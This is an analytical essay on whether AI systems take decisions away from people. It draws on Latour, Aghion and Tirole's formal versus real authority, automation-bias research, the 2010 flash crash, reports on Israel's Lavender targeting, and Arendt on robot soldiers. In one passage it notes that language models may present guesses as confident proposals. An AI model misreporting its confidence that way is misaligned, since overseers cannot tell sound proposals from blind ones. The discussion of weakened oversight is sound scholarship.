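The French sociologist Bruno Latour found a smaller example in the hydraulic door-closer, which shuts a door after each person goes through. A building could instead employ a porter or try to train every visitor to shut the door. Latour described the closer as a delegate that takes over the porter's work. But the closer also makes the door harder to push. Latour wrote in a 1988 article, quoted in *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999), that these doors discriminate against very small and very old people, and against anyone carrying packages.

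The building's manager probably just wanted to keep out the cold. No one decided that furniture removers should struggle, and the door closer did not decide it either. It pushes equally hard against everyone, and the outcomes differ because the people differ. Joerges explains that for Latour a thing has power only through its connections with other things, so even a millionaire has trouble with the door if he is carrying boxes.

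In Winner's best-known example, someone supposedly did intend the result. About 200 bridges cross the parkways of Long Island, near New York City, and some leave as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses built them low to keep out twelve-foot buses. This would make his park at Jones Beach hard to reach for poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by public transport. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

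Joerges checked the evidence and found it thin. Caro's account of the bridges rested on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who recalled measuring a bridge with a yardstick. Joerges knew of no earlier source for the motive. The United States banned buses and lorries from parkways almost everywhere, so Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to. Visitors could take ordinary roads to the Long Island beaches. American engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal and, because of the ban, served no purpose.

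Joerges called Moses an undemocratic scoundrel and thought he shared the racism of his class. But the ban on buses weakens the claim that the low bridges kept people from the beach. At most, the bridges would have made the ban harder to reverse, since a legislature can repeal a rule quickly but would need years to rebuild 200 bridges.

The dispute over Moses's bridges matters less to the amplifier view than its fame suggests. In Winner's version, Moses decided who could reach the beach, and the bridges put his decision into effect for decades but decided nothing themselves. If Joerges is right, there was no secret decision to put into effect.

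Winner's less famous examples are harder for the amplifier view to explain, because nobody seems to have chosen the result. Designers shut disabled people out of buses and buildings mostly through neglect. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, which made sense only for very large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the developers had not intended to concentrate the industry.

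Toyama would probably say that the harvester amplified an existing inequality between large and small farms. That seems right, but amplifying an inequality is different from amplifying what people intend. The harvester helped determine who stayed in business, although its makers had not chosen that outcome and the machine could not make choices. Earlier technologies could therefore shift power without any person or machine deciding to shift it.

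### Organisations as artificial decision-makers

Organisations are a closer precedent for AI because they decide individual cases. Suppose a bank's three-member committee grants a loan only if the applicant has enough income, good security and a sound business plan. The members vote on each condition separately.

| | Enough income? | Good security? | Sound plan? | Would this member lend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
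| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lends |

Suppose a bank's three-member committee votes separately on each condition for a loan. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the bank lends the money although all three members would have refused. The decision belongs to the committee and its voting rule rather than to any member. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have used puzzles of this kind to argue that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members.

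Runciman argues that modern states and corporations are artificial agents in this sense, built centuries before computers. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) called the state an artificial man and compared it to a watch. Hobbes thought that groups were usually stupider than the individuals in them, and he wanted a mechanism that would work even with a fool in charge. According to Runciman, the state's special power is that it can act on a scale no person could manage. In his view, people handed over control to these artificial agents, and the results included both longer lives and world wars.

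Toyama cannot object that a state is not a technology, because he put democracy on his list of tools. That objection would also be hard to reconcile with *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which places large AI models in the same family as markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. The paper argues that all of these compress what many people know into something simpler that others can act on. For example, a copper buyer who sees the price rise can use less copper without knowing that a mine has flooded. A large model similarly compresses a vast body of text and pictures.

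Such summaries leave things out, and the omissions can favour one group over another. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, give the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Standard grades let buyers order wheat without inspecting it. But the owners of the grain elevators could buy wheat of different qualities and mix just enough good grain into the poor grain to sell the mixture at a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed, but struggled to fight the system because its unfairness was hard to explain.

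Runciman considers a state an agent even if it has no mind, whereas Farrell and colleagues think that people wrongly imagine agents behind markets and states, and make the same mistake with chatbots. They accept that a future AI system could be an intelligent agent, but in 2025 they considered all existing systems very far from perceiving a changing world, revising their beliefs about it and setting new goals. Coding agents already do some of this, since they revise their plans when a program fails. On either view, long before anyone built a large AI model, people lived under decisions that no individual had made.

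### The people inside

Defenders of Harari's contrast can reply that these bodies consist of people. An official who receives an order can refuse it, leak it to a newspaper or interpret it in a way its author didn't expect. Any member of the loan committee could notice that all three opposed the loan and ask for another vote. Nobody can intervene in this way when a landmine goes off, but landmines don't run institutions such as welfare systems.

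Farrell and Shalizi give good evidence for this reply, though they were arguing about something else. They follow Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and the study of organisations, who held that officials at every level rework an organisation's goals as well as carrying them out. The Work Projects Administration, an American jobs programme of the 1930s, had to balance reviving the economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed, and had no formula for doing so. Officials also rework goals for their own benefit. When China's leaders began to judge provincial officials by economic growth, some of those officials manipulated the figures.

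A bureaucracy's decisions contain many human decisions, so bureaucracy is a weaker precedent for AI that decides in place of humans than Runciman's comparison with robots suggests. Runciman himself says that states and corporations have never fully escaped their human make-up, and that thinking machines may change this.

But the presence of people does not guarantee good sense or mercy. Farrell and Shalizi recall that officials in Mao's China exaggerated harvests. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The officials had used their discretion, and the result was worse than an honest count would have produced. The presence of people in an organisation therefore means that somebody could have acted differently, but it is little evidence of how often anybody did.

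### Older deciders and AI compared

The table compares five of these cases. "People inside" means people who can affect an individual outcome after the process has started, excluding those who built the system.

| | Range of situations | Learning | Choice of means | People inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | The speed of one engine | None | None | None needed, though an attendant can step in |
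| Landmine | Pressure on one plate | None | None | None |
| Bureaucracy | Almost anything that officials can put in a file | Slow, through experience and new rules | Wide | Many, at most stages |
| Credit score | Loan applicants with the right records | From past repayments, when the bank builds or updates it | None when scoring an applicant | Few or none, unless staff review the result |
| AI agent | Many tasks that people can describe in words and software can carry out | In training, and from results during a task | Wide, including intermediate goals | Anywhere from someone approving each step to nobody |

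These systems differ in degree in the range of information they respond to. A mechanical governor responds to one quantity, a credit score to perhaps dozens, and an AI agent to whatever it can read. Bureaucracies already covered an enormous range, and in some respects still cover more than AI agents do, since an official can visit a house and check it for damp.

Unlike the other three, the governor and the landmine do not learn, so learning distinguishes AI from some older systems but not all of them. The draughts program that Wiener described was learning from its games in the 1950s. He saw no definite limit to how far such machines could develop, though he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. A bank also learns when it tightens its rules after a bad year, even if it has no computer.

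Institutions already chose how to pursue the goals they were given before AI. A ministry told to reduce homelessness can build flats, subsidise rents or change the definition of homelessness so that fewer people are counted. An AI agent may have similar freedom on a smaller scale, and more than a credit-scoring system, which only estimates how likely a borrower is to repay.

The best candidate for a difference of kind is that an AI agent can choose among many means with no person involved in carrying out the action. No older case in the table combines these two features, shown in the last two columns. The landmine worked without a person but had no choice of means, while the bureaucracy had a wide choice of means but needed people at most stages. Cutting a hundred officials to one is a change of degree, but replacing that one official removes the last person who could refuse.

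Whether an AI agent differs in kind from earlier technologies depends on how people set it up. If an employee must approve each step and has time to read what she is approving, the arrangement is closer to a small bureaucracy. Even without her, an engineer may be able to shut the agent down, but that stops the whole task without letting anyone reconsider a particular case. If there is a difference in kind, it therefore applies to some uses of AI agents and not to AI in general.

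An AI system also depends on many people, whose words and judgments shape what it produces. Farrell and colleagues observe that an applicant who asks a chatbot to write a cover letter is really dealing at a distance with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. But unlike a clerk, who can leave an order he disapproves of in a drawer, the people whose writing trained the model cannot hold up the letter, because they will never hear about it.

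## How a system comes to decide while a person stays formally in charge

Organisations that use AI for important decisions often require a person to approve what the system proposes, or at least give someone the power to stop it. Engineers call this keeping a human in the loop. A manager who approves every proposal has the right to decide but very little influence on what happens. Her formal authority is therefore not enough to answer Harari, even though she makes the final decision and the system officially only advises.

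### The right to decide and control over the decision

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but the board may follow the top executives, who in turn often approve whatever the company's divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole attribute this gap to information. A boss can always reverse her subordinate's decision, but she will usually let it stand if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

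Their model has a principal and an agent, who are easier to tell apart from AI agents if one calls them the overseer and the delegate. The overseer can choose one of several projects or none, and at first neither of them knows what any project would bring. Both then investigate. The overseer learns everything about the projects with probability *E*, and the delegate does so with probability *e*. There are three possible results:

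- If the overseer is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the delegate wants.
- If only the delegate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it.
- If neither is informed, nothing happens, because a blind choice could be disastrous.

The delegate has real authority when only he is informed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose a bank manager must approve the terms of every business loan, and an assistant looks for suitable terms. She knows enough to choose the terms herself in 60 per cent of cases, so *E* is 0.6, and the assistant finds good terms half the time, so *e* is 0.5. The bank then replaces the assistant with an AI system and gives her many more cases. *E* falls to 0.1 and *e* rises to 0.95.

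| | With the assistant | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The manager chooses the terms | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| The delegate chooses the terms | 0.20 | 0.855 |
| Nobody finds suitable terms | 0.20 | 0.045 |

The delegate's real authority has risen from 0.20 to about 0.86, although the manager's job description is the same and every loan still needs her signature. Changing only *E* would have raised that authority to 0.45, and changing only *e* would have raised it to 0.38. Those two increases add up to about 0.43, so roughly a third of the total rise of about 0.66 comes from the changes happening together.

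The manager may have benefited from this. Let *B* be the bank's profit on the terms she would choose if she knew everything, and let α be the average fraction of that profit the bank makes on the delegate's favourite terms. Ignoring the cost of her time, the expected profit is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. This is (0.60 + 0.20α)*B* with the assistant and (0.10 + 0.855α)*B* with the AI system. If α is the same for both, the system is more profitable whenever α is above about 0.76. A bank could therefore take away most of a manager's real authority without anyone making a mistake.

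A system could also come to decide without anybody planning it. In the model, the overseer keeps investigating until the effort of a little more checking outweighs its benefit, which is (1 − α*e*)*B*. This benefit shrinks as the delegate gets better, so she has less reason to check. If α is 0.9, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the benefit from 0.55*B* to about 0.15*B*.

### Where the model fits AI systems badly

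Aghion and Tirole had human subordinates in mind. In their model, a subordinate gets a private benefit from his favourite project, such as experience that helps his career. He works harder when his boss is less likely to overrule him, which gives her a reason to interfere less. They also found that a firm should give its managers slightly too many people to supervise, because subordinates show more initiative when their boss is too busy to interfere with everyone.

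An AI system doesn't put less effort into its work when a manager overrules it. How often it finds good loan terms depends on factors such as its training and the records it can consult. A bank can so check a system much more strictly than it would check a person, and the argument for overloading managers does not apply. In this respect, AI systems should be easier to supervise than people.

In another respect, language models are harder to supervise. Aghion and Tirole assume that a delegate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing. A language model may instead guess and present the guess as a confident proposal. In the bank example, the 4.5 per cent of cases in which neither party knows anything would then also end in a loan, and the manager could not easily tell these loans from the rest.

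The overseer in the model also knows how well the delegate's favourite projects usually serve her (α). A manager might learn this about an assistant over several years. She may know much less about how well a system's proposals serve the bank, particularly if the supplier updates the system every few months.

The overseer either learns about the projects or doesn't, and once informed she always follows her own judgment. A real reviewer may learn about a case mostly from the system she is supposed to check, or may know enough to object but go along with the system anyway.

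### Choosing what the person sees

Suppose an AI system reduces 500 job applications to a shortlist of ten. The hiring manager can reject all ten, but she cannot choose anyone else because she doesn't know who the other applicants are. She still has formal authority over all 500 applications, but the system has in effect rejected 490 of them.

In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, who builds AI tools for government, describes a less obvious case. Lawyers advise him to make sure that officials do not delegate decisions to AI, but he argues that this is harder than it sounds. A ministry that asks the public about a proposed law may receive a great many replies. Officials have traditionally read these and sorted them into themes, but an AI system can now do that, while the minister still decides what to do about the law.

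But sorting replies takes judgment and, as benjosaur puts it, earlier decisions set the scope of the final one. If a shopkeeper writes that a new parking charge would drive away his elderly customers, the system could correctly label the reply a complaint about business, old people or transport. If it files most such replies under business, the minister may consider compensating shops and never think of exempting pensioners.

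Even before AI, ministers rarely read every reply to a consultation, and two teams of civil servants would have summarised the replies differently. benjosaur therefore does not treat a different outcome as proof that people have lost influence. A change in the range of outcomes over many consultations would be better evidence. There is some reason to expect such a change, because officials' differing biases may partly cancel out, while a single system used across a government could have the same bias every time.

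A recommendation can also change how much evidence people demand, even when they see all of it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared people who received AI recommendations with people who did not. It used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence they need before saying yes (the criterion).

For example, imagine two reviewers who each examine 50 fraudulent and 50 honest benefit claims.

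| | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Correct judgments | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reviewer | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 75 | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| Ready reviewer | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 75 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

If *H* is the share of fraudulent claims that a reviewer flags, *F* is the share of honest claims the reviewer flags, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then sensitivity is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and the criterion is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. The reviewers are equally accurate and equally good at telling fraud from honesty, but the one who flags claims more readily accuses four times as many honest people.

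In the experiment, participants were cautious about saying yes without recommendations, while recommendations made them readier to say yes but left their overall performance unchanged. Knowing more about the task helped people distinguish cases that warranted a yes from those that didn't, but it did not affect how readily they said yes. An employer who measured only accuracy would have missed the shift, and training reviewers in the subject might not have prevented it. However, the task was fixed, and people who can question a system or ask it for more evidence may behave differently.

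Research on oversight usually focuses on the person using the system. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), this leaves out the people the decision affects. The point applies to the benefits office, where an honest claimant cannot know whether her reviewer was cautious or ready.

### Getting used to the system

People who work with an automated aid often follow its advice without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It can lead to an error of commission, such as switching off a healthy engine because the aid wrongly reports a fire, or an error of omission, such as missing a real fire because the aid did not report one.

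Much of the early research came from aviation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed such errors largely to attention. People with several tasks stop watching the one that seems to run on its own. They reported the problem among experts as well as beginners, and practice or instructions did not reliably remove it.

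In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require. He also thought the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in those decisions. It also mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

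A reviewer who follows a system more often than her own opinion isn't necessarily biased. Suppose the system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time and she does so 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 23 questions in every hundred. The system will be right on 19 of these and the reviewer on 4. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from 95 to 80 per cent.

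Her opinion may still be worth acting on if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that yes and no are correct equally often, and that "yes" means cutting off a family's benefits. When the system answers yes and she disagrees, the odds are 19 to 4 that the system is right. She should still refuse if wrongly cutting off a family is more than about five times as bad as wrongly paying one. Otherwise she can improve on the system only by identifying which disagreements she is right about, which requires information that the system lacks or has misread.

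*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people in roughly this position, who judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. It concludes that giving such people useful help is not easy. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who starts from the system's answer may look for reasons it is right and feel that she has checked it.

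Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay and so have reason to finish quickly. These five studies gave them unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Even among the studies that did find bias, the evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work.

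The survey suggests that many participants relied on the system because they had no incentive to review its advice properly. This is plausible, but there are few studies, and most of those that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging what is in front of them. Expertise, motivation and difficulty varied together, so their effects are hard to separate. Parasuraman and Manzey had also found complacency in experts, particularly busy ones, and an expert whose employer doubles her caseload may behave more like someone paid by the task.

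Design can make some difference to how readily people defer to a system. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested interfaces that made people think before accepting a system's advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. People relied on wrong advice less with these interfaces than with ones that only explained the advice. But they liked the most effective designs least, which gives an employer or a software company a reason to drop them.

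Habit can also help people keep control of decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. The judges kept the formal right to decide throughout, but their real authority shrank and then recovered. An organisation that introduces a system therefore does not always defer to it more over time.

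### When correction comes too late

Wiener warned that even an alert and well-informed overseer may be too slow to correct a fast machine. He compared the problem to driving, where the car may hit a wall before the driver has seen the danger and reacted to it.

A simple formula shows how much depends on speed:

decisions taken before correction = rate × delay.

A clerk who misunderstands a rule and decides 5 cases an hour will have decided 80 by the time a supervisor corrects her after 16 working hours. A system that makes 50 decisions a second will have made 6,000 by the time someone stops it after two minutes. Someone would have to stop it within 1.6 seconds to limit the total to 80.

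An office of 75 clerks working from the same mistaken instruction would also reach 6,000 decisions, but it would take them 16 hours. One of them might notice the mistake on the first morning, and her supervisor would have two days to act on it. The system's two minutes leave time for little except a prepared response.

The formula counts all the system's decisions, of which perhaps only a few are wrong. If one in a hundred is wrong, the system makes 60 mistakes in two minutes. How serious that is depends on whether the mistakes can be undone. Wrongly declining 60 card payments is less serious than launching 60 mistaken air strikes, because the bank's customers can try again and nobody can reverse the strikes.

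Approving each decision in advance would avoid the delay, but it would take many reviewers. If each case took 20 seconds to review, a system making 50 decisions a second would keep 1,000 reviewers busy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three roles: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews overall results. Organisations with very fast systems have to use one of the last two or slow the systems down.

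Time pressure weakens oversight even when a person can approve decisions in advance. Aghion and Tirole worked out how long a boss should investigate a new product that will soon be obsolete. Every day she spends checking is a day without sales, so the shorter the product's life, the less she checks. If she expects her subordinate's proposals to be good enough, she approves them without checking. In another case they considered, the boss lets work start without approval and can stop it later at some cost, so she steps in only when she expects to prevent harm greater than that cost.

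Wiener added that an off switch is useless to someone who does not know when to press it. He compared such a person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder. The patient's muscles work but send the brain no information about the body's position, so he falls over as surely as if he were paralysed.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

A well-documented example occurred in American financial markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares, investigated it, and their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes what happened almost second by second. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post, reproduces most of the report's summary.

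At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about government debt in Europe, a mutual fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows an index of large American companies, and the fund was selling to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held. It could have used a broker or entered the orders by hand, but it chose an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

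The instruction was risky because it tied the algorithm's selling speed to trading volume. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

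At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders the chance to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing in the official report supports its claim. Five seconds is too short for a committee to meet or for most people to work out what is happening. People had decided beforehand what conditions should stop trading, and left a machine to detect them.

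Human judgment played a larger part in the second half of the crash. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after extreme price movements so that staff could assess the risks. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the investigation, recalled in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* interviews in which these firms said they had not known whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of faulty data. Many had cut back their trading or stopped it. This was prudent for each firm, but it left some shares with almost no buyers. Procter & Gamble, a large maker of household goods, had already fallen 23 per cent, and its loss reached 36 per cent before it recovered. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

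Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., once people had had time to check their data. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. These trades could still be reversed hours later because a share sale is an entry in a record. Understanding the crash took much longer, and Berman reported that a dedicated team needed three months to assemble the data on share trading.

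The fund's sale took about 20 minutes, so a person watching the price fall could presumably have stopped the algorithm, as the fund had every right to do. Drum (2010) commented that such things were no longer happening at human speeds, which is true of the 14 seconds in which 27,000 contracts changed hands but less true of the sale.

Part of the explanation may be that familiar signals were reassuring. Berman said that the number of orders close to the current price had stayed stable for most of the afternoon, and that the gap between buying and selling prices remained small even as prices fell. Investigators later found from the complete record that offers to buy had fallen from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to about 1,000. A trader relying on the usual signals could still act but, like Wiener's patient, who could not sense that he was falling, had no warning.

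The fund chose the rule, and the algorithm applied it to each minute's trading with almost no discretion, as a credit-scoring system applies a cut-off to each applicant. But the fund did not effectively choose how quickly it sold on 6 May, because that depended largely on trading by other firms' computers. An earlier sale of similar size had combined manual orders with algorithms that took account of price and time, and its first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

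### Approving military targets

In April 2024, the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system they said the Israeli army used to identify people to kill in Gaza. Fortune (2024) and other outlets reported on the investigation, which the journalist Yuval Abraham based on the testimony of six intelligence officers. According to a Utrecht University blog post, the officers said the system had marked 37,000 people at its peak.

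The officers said the human in the loop did very little. According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave sweeping approval early in the war for officers to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why Lavender had chosen someone or the intelligence behind the choice. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man.

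At that rate, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Studying each name for an hour would take 37,000 hours, or a little over nine 40-hour weeks for a team of 100 analysts. A proper review would have been slow and taken a lot of labor, but a large army could have done one if it chose to. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* links the short reviews to the number of targets, since the army's systems could generate more in a day than its staff could in a year.

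Habit seems to have played a part too. Common Dreams reported that, according to an officer identified as B., staff at first checked for machine errors but at some point came to rely on the automatic system. They knew it made mistakes. The investigation reported an error rate of 10 per cent (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024), which would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked if it applied to the whole list. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian.

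The Israeli army disputed this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, as International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reported, and described its software as one of several tools that help analysts gather and study intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently, according to The Conversation.

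The Israeli army and +972 Magazine agree that people authorised the strikes, and the magazine itself pointed out that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether those people had real authority. The army's rule requiring independent examination does not refute the officers' testimony, because officers could still spend only 20 seconds on it. The army also denies that such a system exists, which contradicts the testimony more directly, unless the army and the journalists mean different things by "identifies". The testimony of six officers is serious evidence about what they did, but weaker evidence about practice across the whole army.

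We could learn much more from records of the approvals. Aghion and Tirole suggested measuring real authority partly by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They warned that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to be rejected, but this is less of a problem with a system that does not try to please its reviewers. If about one name in ten was wrong and officers rejected far fewer than that, their approval cannot have been much of a safeguard. An army could also slip names it knows to be wrong into the list and count how many its officers catch.

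If the testimony is accurate, senior officers decided that junior officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence. An officer with 20 seconds per name lost most of his real authority, but the commanders who allowed this kept theirs and could have given him more time. Low rejection rates would therefore not show that Lavender had taken control of the campaign.

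## Ruling without the cooperation of many people

Even an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can refuse to approve one. Rulers have always had to allow for such refusals, because no ruler can personally arrest, tax or shoot many people. If machines did this work, a ruler could keep the same power with the cooperation of far fewer people.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Étienne de La Boétie wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* in the early 1550s, while he was a student in France. He asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him". He doubted that palace guards explained it, since more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than saved by them. He thought what protected a tyrant was a chain of people who profited from him. Five or six favourites had his ear, six hundred people profited under them, and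 the six hundred put six thousand more in charge of provinces and money.

On these figures, the tyrant personally manages only six people and rules everyone else through them. The arrangement is also dangerous for him. La Boétie noted that favourites had killed most earlier tyrants, because they knew better than anyone how little a tyrant could be trusted.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume put the argument more generally in *Of the First Principles of Government* in 1741. He wrote that the governed are always stronger than the few who govern them, so rulers have only opinion to support them. By "opinion" he meant people's beliefs that the government is useful, that the ruler has a right to rule, and that owners have a right to their property. In his example, a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power,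 "like men, by their opinion".

Hume also considered whether a tyrant could rule by fear alone. He thought not, because one man can overpower only a few people by his own strength. People fear a tyrant because they expect others to carry out his threats. But this argument depends on the limits of one man's bodily strength. A man with an army of obedient machines could use force against far more people, and his subjects would have reason to fear him whatever anyone else thought.

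Neither writer's argument requires a ruler to have the support of most people. La Boétie's peasants and Hume's unarmed Egyptians could hate the ruler without endangering him, as long as the soldiers and officials stayed loyal. The check on the ruler therefore came from a minority that was often corrupt.

In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) used *power* for what people have when they act together, and *violence* for force that relies on implements such as guns. Violence, unlike power, can to some extent do without large numbers of people. A robber with a knife has power (*Macht*) over his victim in Weber's sense, but Arendt would call it violence. Her statement that power can never grow out of the barrel of a gun is therefore partly a matter of definition. But she also made the factual claim that a government can no longer use its weapons once its own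 forces stop obeying.

Arendt supported this with recent cases. In the Hungarian uprising of 1956, weapons passed to the rebels within hours. During the French student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle left Paris to see General Massu, and she thought he had to win the army's support with concessions because commands would not have been enough. She did not think peaceful protest always wins. If Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, she wrote, the result would have been massacre and submission.

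### What a robot soldier takes over

Arendt thought better weapons had hardly affected revolutions, since governments had always been far better armed than their people. A machine gun may let one soldier do the work of fifty riflemen, so a ruler needs fewer soldiers. But the ruler still needs that one soldier, and loses the gun too if the soldier changes sides.

She allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a button destroy whomever he pleased. She also cited a prediction that they would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The prediction was badly wrong about the date, since armies still recruit people more than half a century later.

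A soldier with a rifle decides how to carry out an order, such as where to stand and whom to shoot, and whether to carry it out at all. A faster gun leaves both decisions to him. A robot soldier has to decide how to carry out an order, which requires a wide choice of means, but its builders can leave out the ability to refuse. The danger Arendt described therefore comes from a machine that makes many decisions but never refuses an order. Harari's comparison with Vortigern's mercenaries points to the opposite danger, since Vortigern's trouble began when his soldiers stopped obeying him.

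Arendt's man with a button can destroy people, which is easier than governing them. She thought that rule by terror eventually paralyses a country, and that Stalin's officials relaxed the terror after his death because they foresaw this. A ruler with robot soldiers would still need people to grow food and repair power stations. He could threaten them, but he could not run the country if he carried out the threat too often. To stop depending on other people altogether, he would need machines to do that work as well.

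### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany without permission. Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting, and the marchers knew their government had praised the Chinese leadership for crushing protests four months earlier. But some militiamen had not reported for duty, and three local party secretaries had joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The officials in charge asked Berlin for instructions, received no clear answer in time, and pulled their forces back, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

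In Leipzig, the men who stayed at home and the officials who waited for instructions made a massacre less likely, even though no order to fire ever came and so nobody had to disobey one.

The refusals in Moscow were more open. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Soldiers drove their tanks into the city as ordered, but some crews went over to Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, who was holding out in the parliament building. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit later said they had refused to storm the building. The coup collapsed on its third day.

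General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing in May 1989, but his refusal made little difference because he was easy to replace. His superiors removed him, and a military court later sent him to prison. His troops went in under other officers, and enough soldiers obeyed that on the night of 3 June the army shot its way to the centre of the city, killing at least several hundred people.

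Forces that obey can also keep a hated ruler in office for a long time. In *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Amor Mundi, 2013), Roger Berkowitz, who directs the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, wrote that Bashar al-Assad had held on in Syria through unlimited violence but with his power permanently diminished. Assad fell in December 2024, when rebels took the country in less than two weeks and many of his soldiers left their posts. As Arendt would have expected, his tanks and aircraft did not save him. But by then the war had lasted more than 13 years and killed hundreds of thousands of people.

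These cases cannot show how often refusal works, because people remember the dramatic ones. They do suggest that a soldier's choice depends on what he expects other soldiers to do. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a simple model of such situations. Suppose an army has 100 soldiers. The first will refuse an order whatever the others do, the second will refuse once one person has, the third once two people have, and so on, until all 100 have refused.

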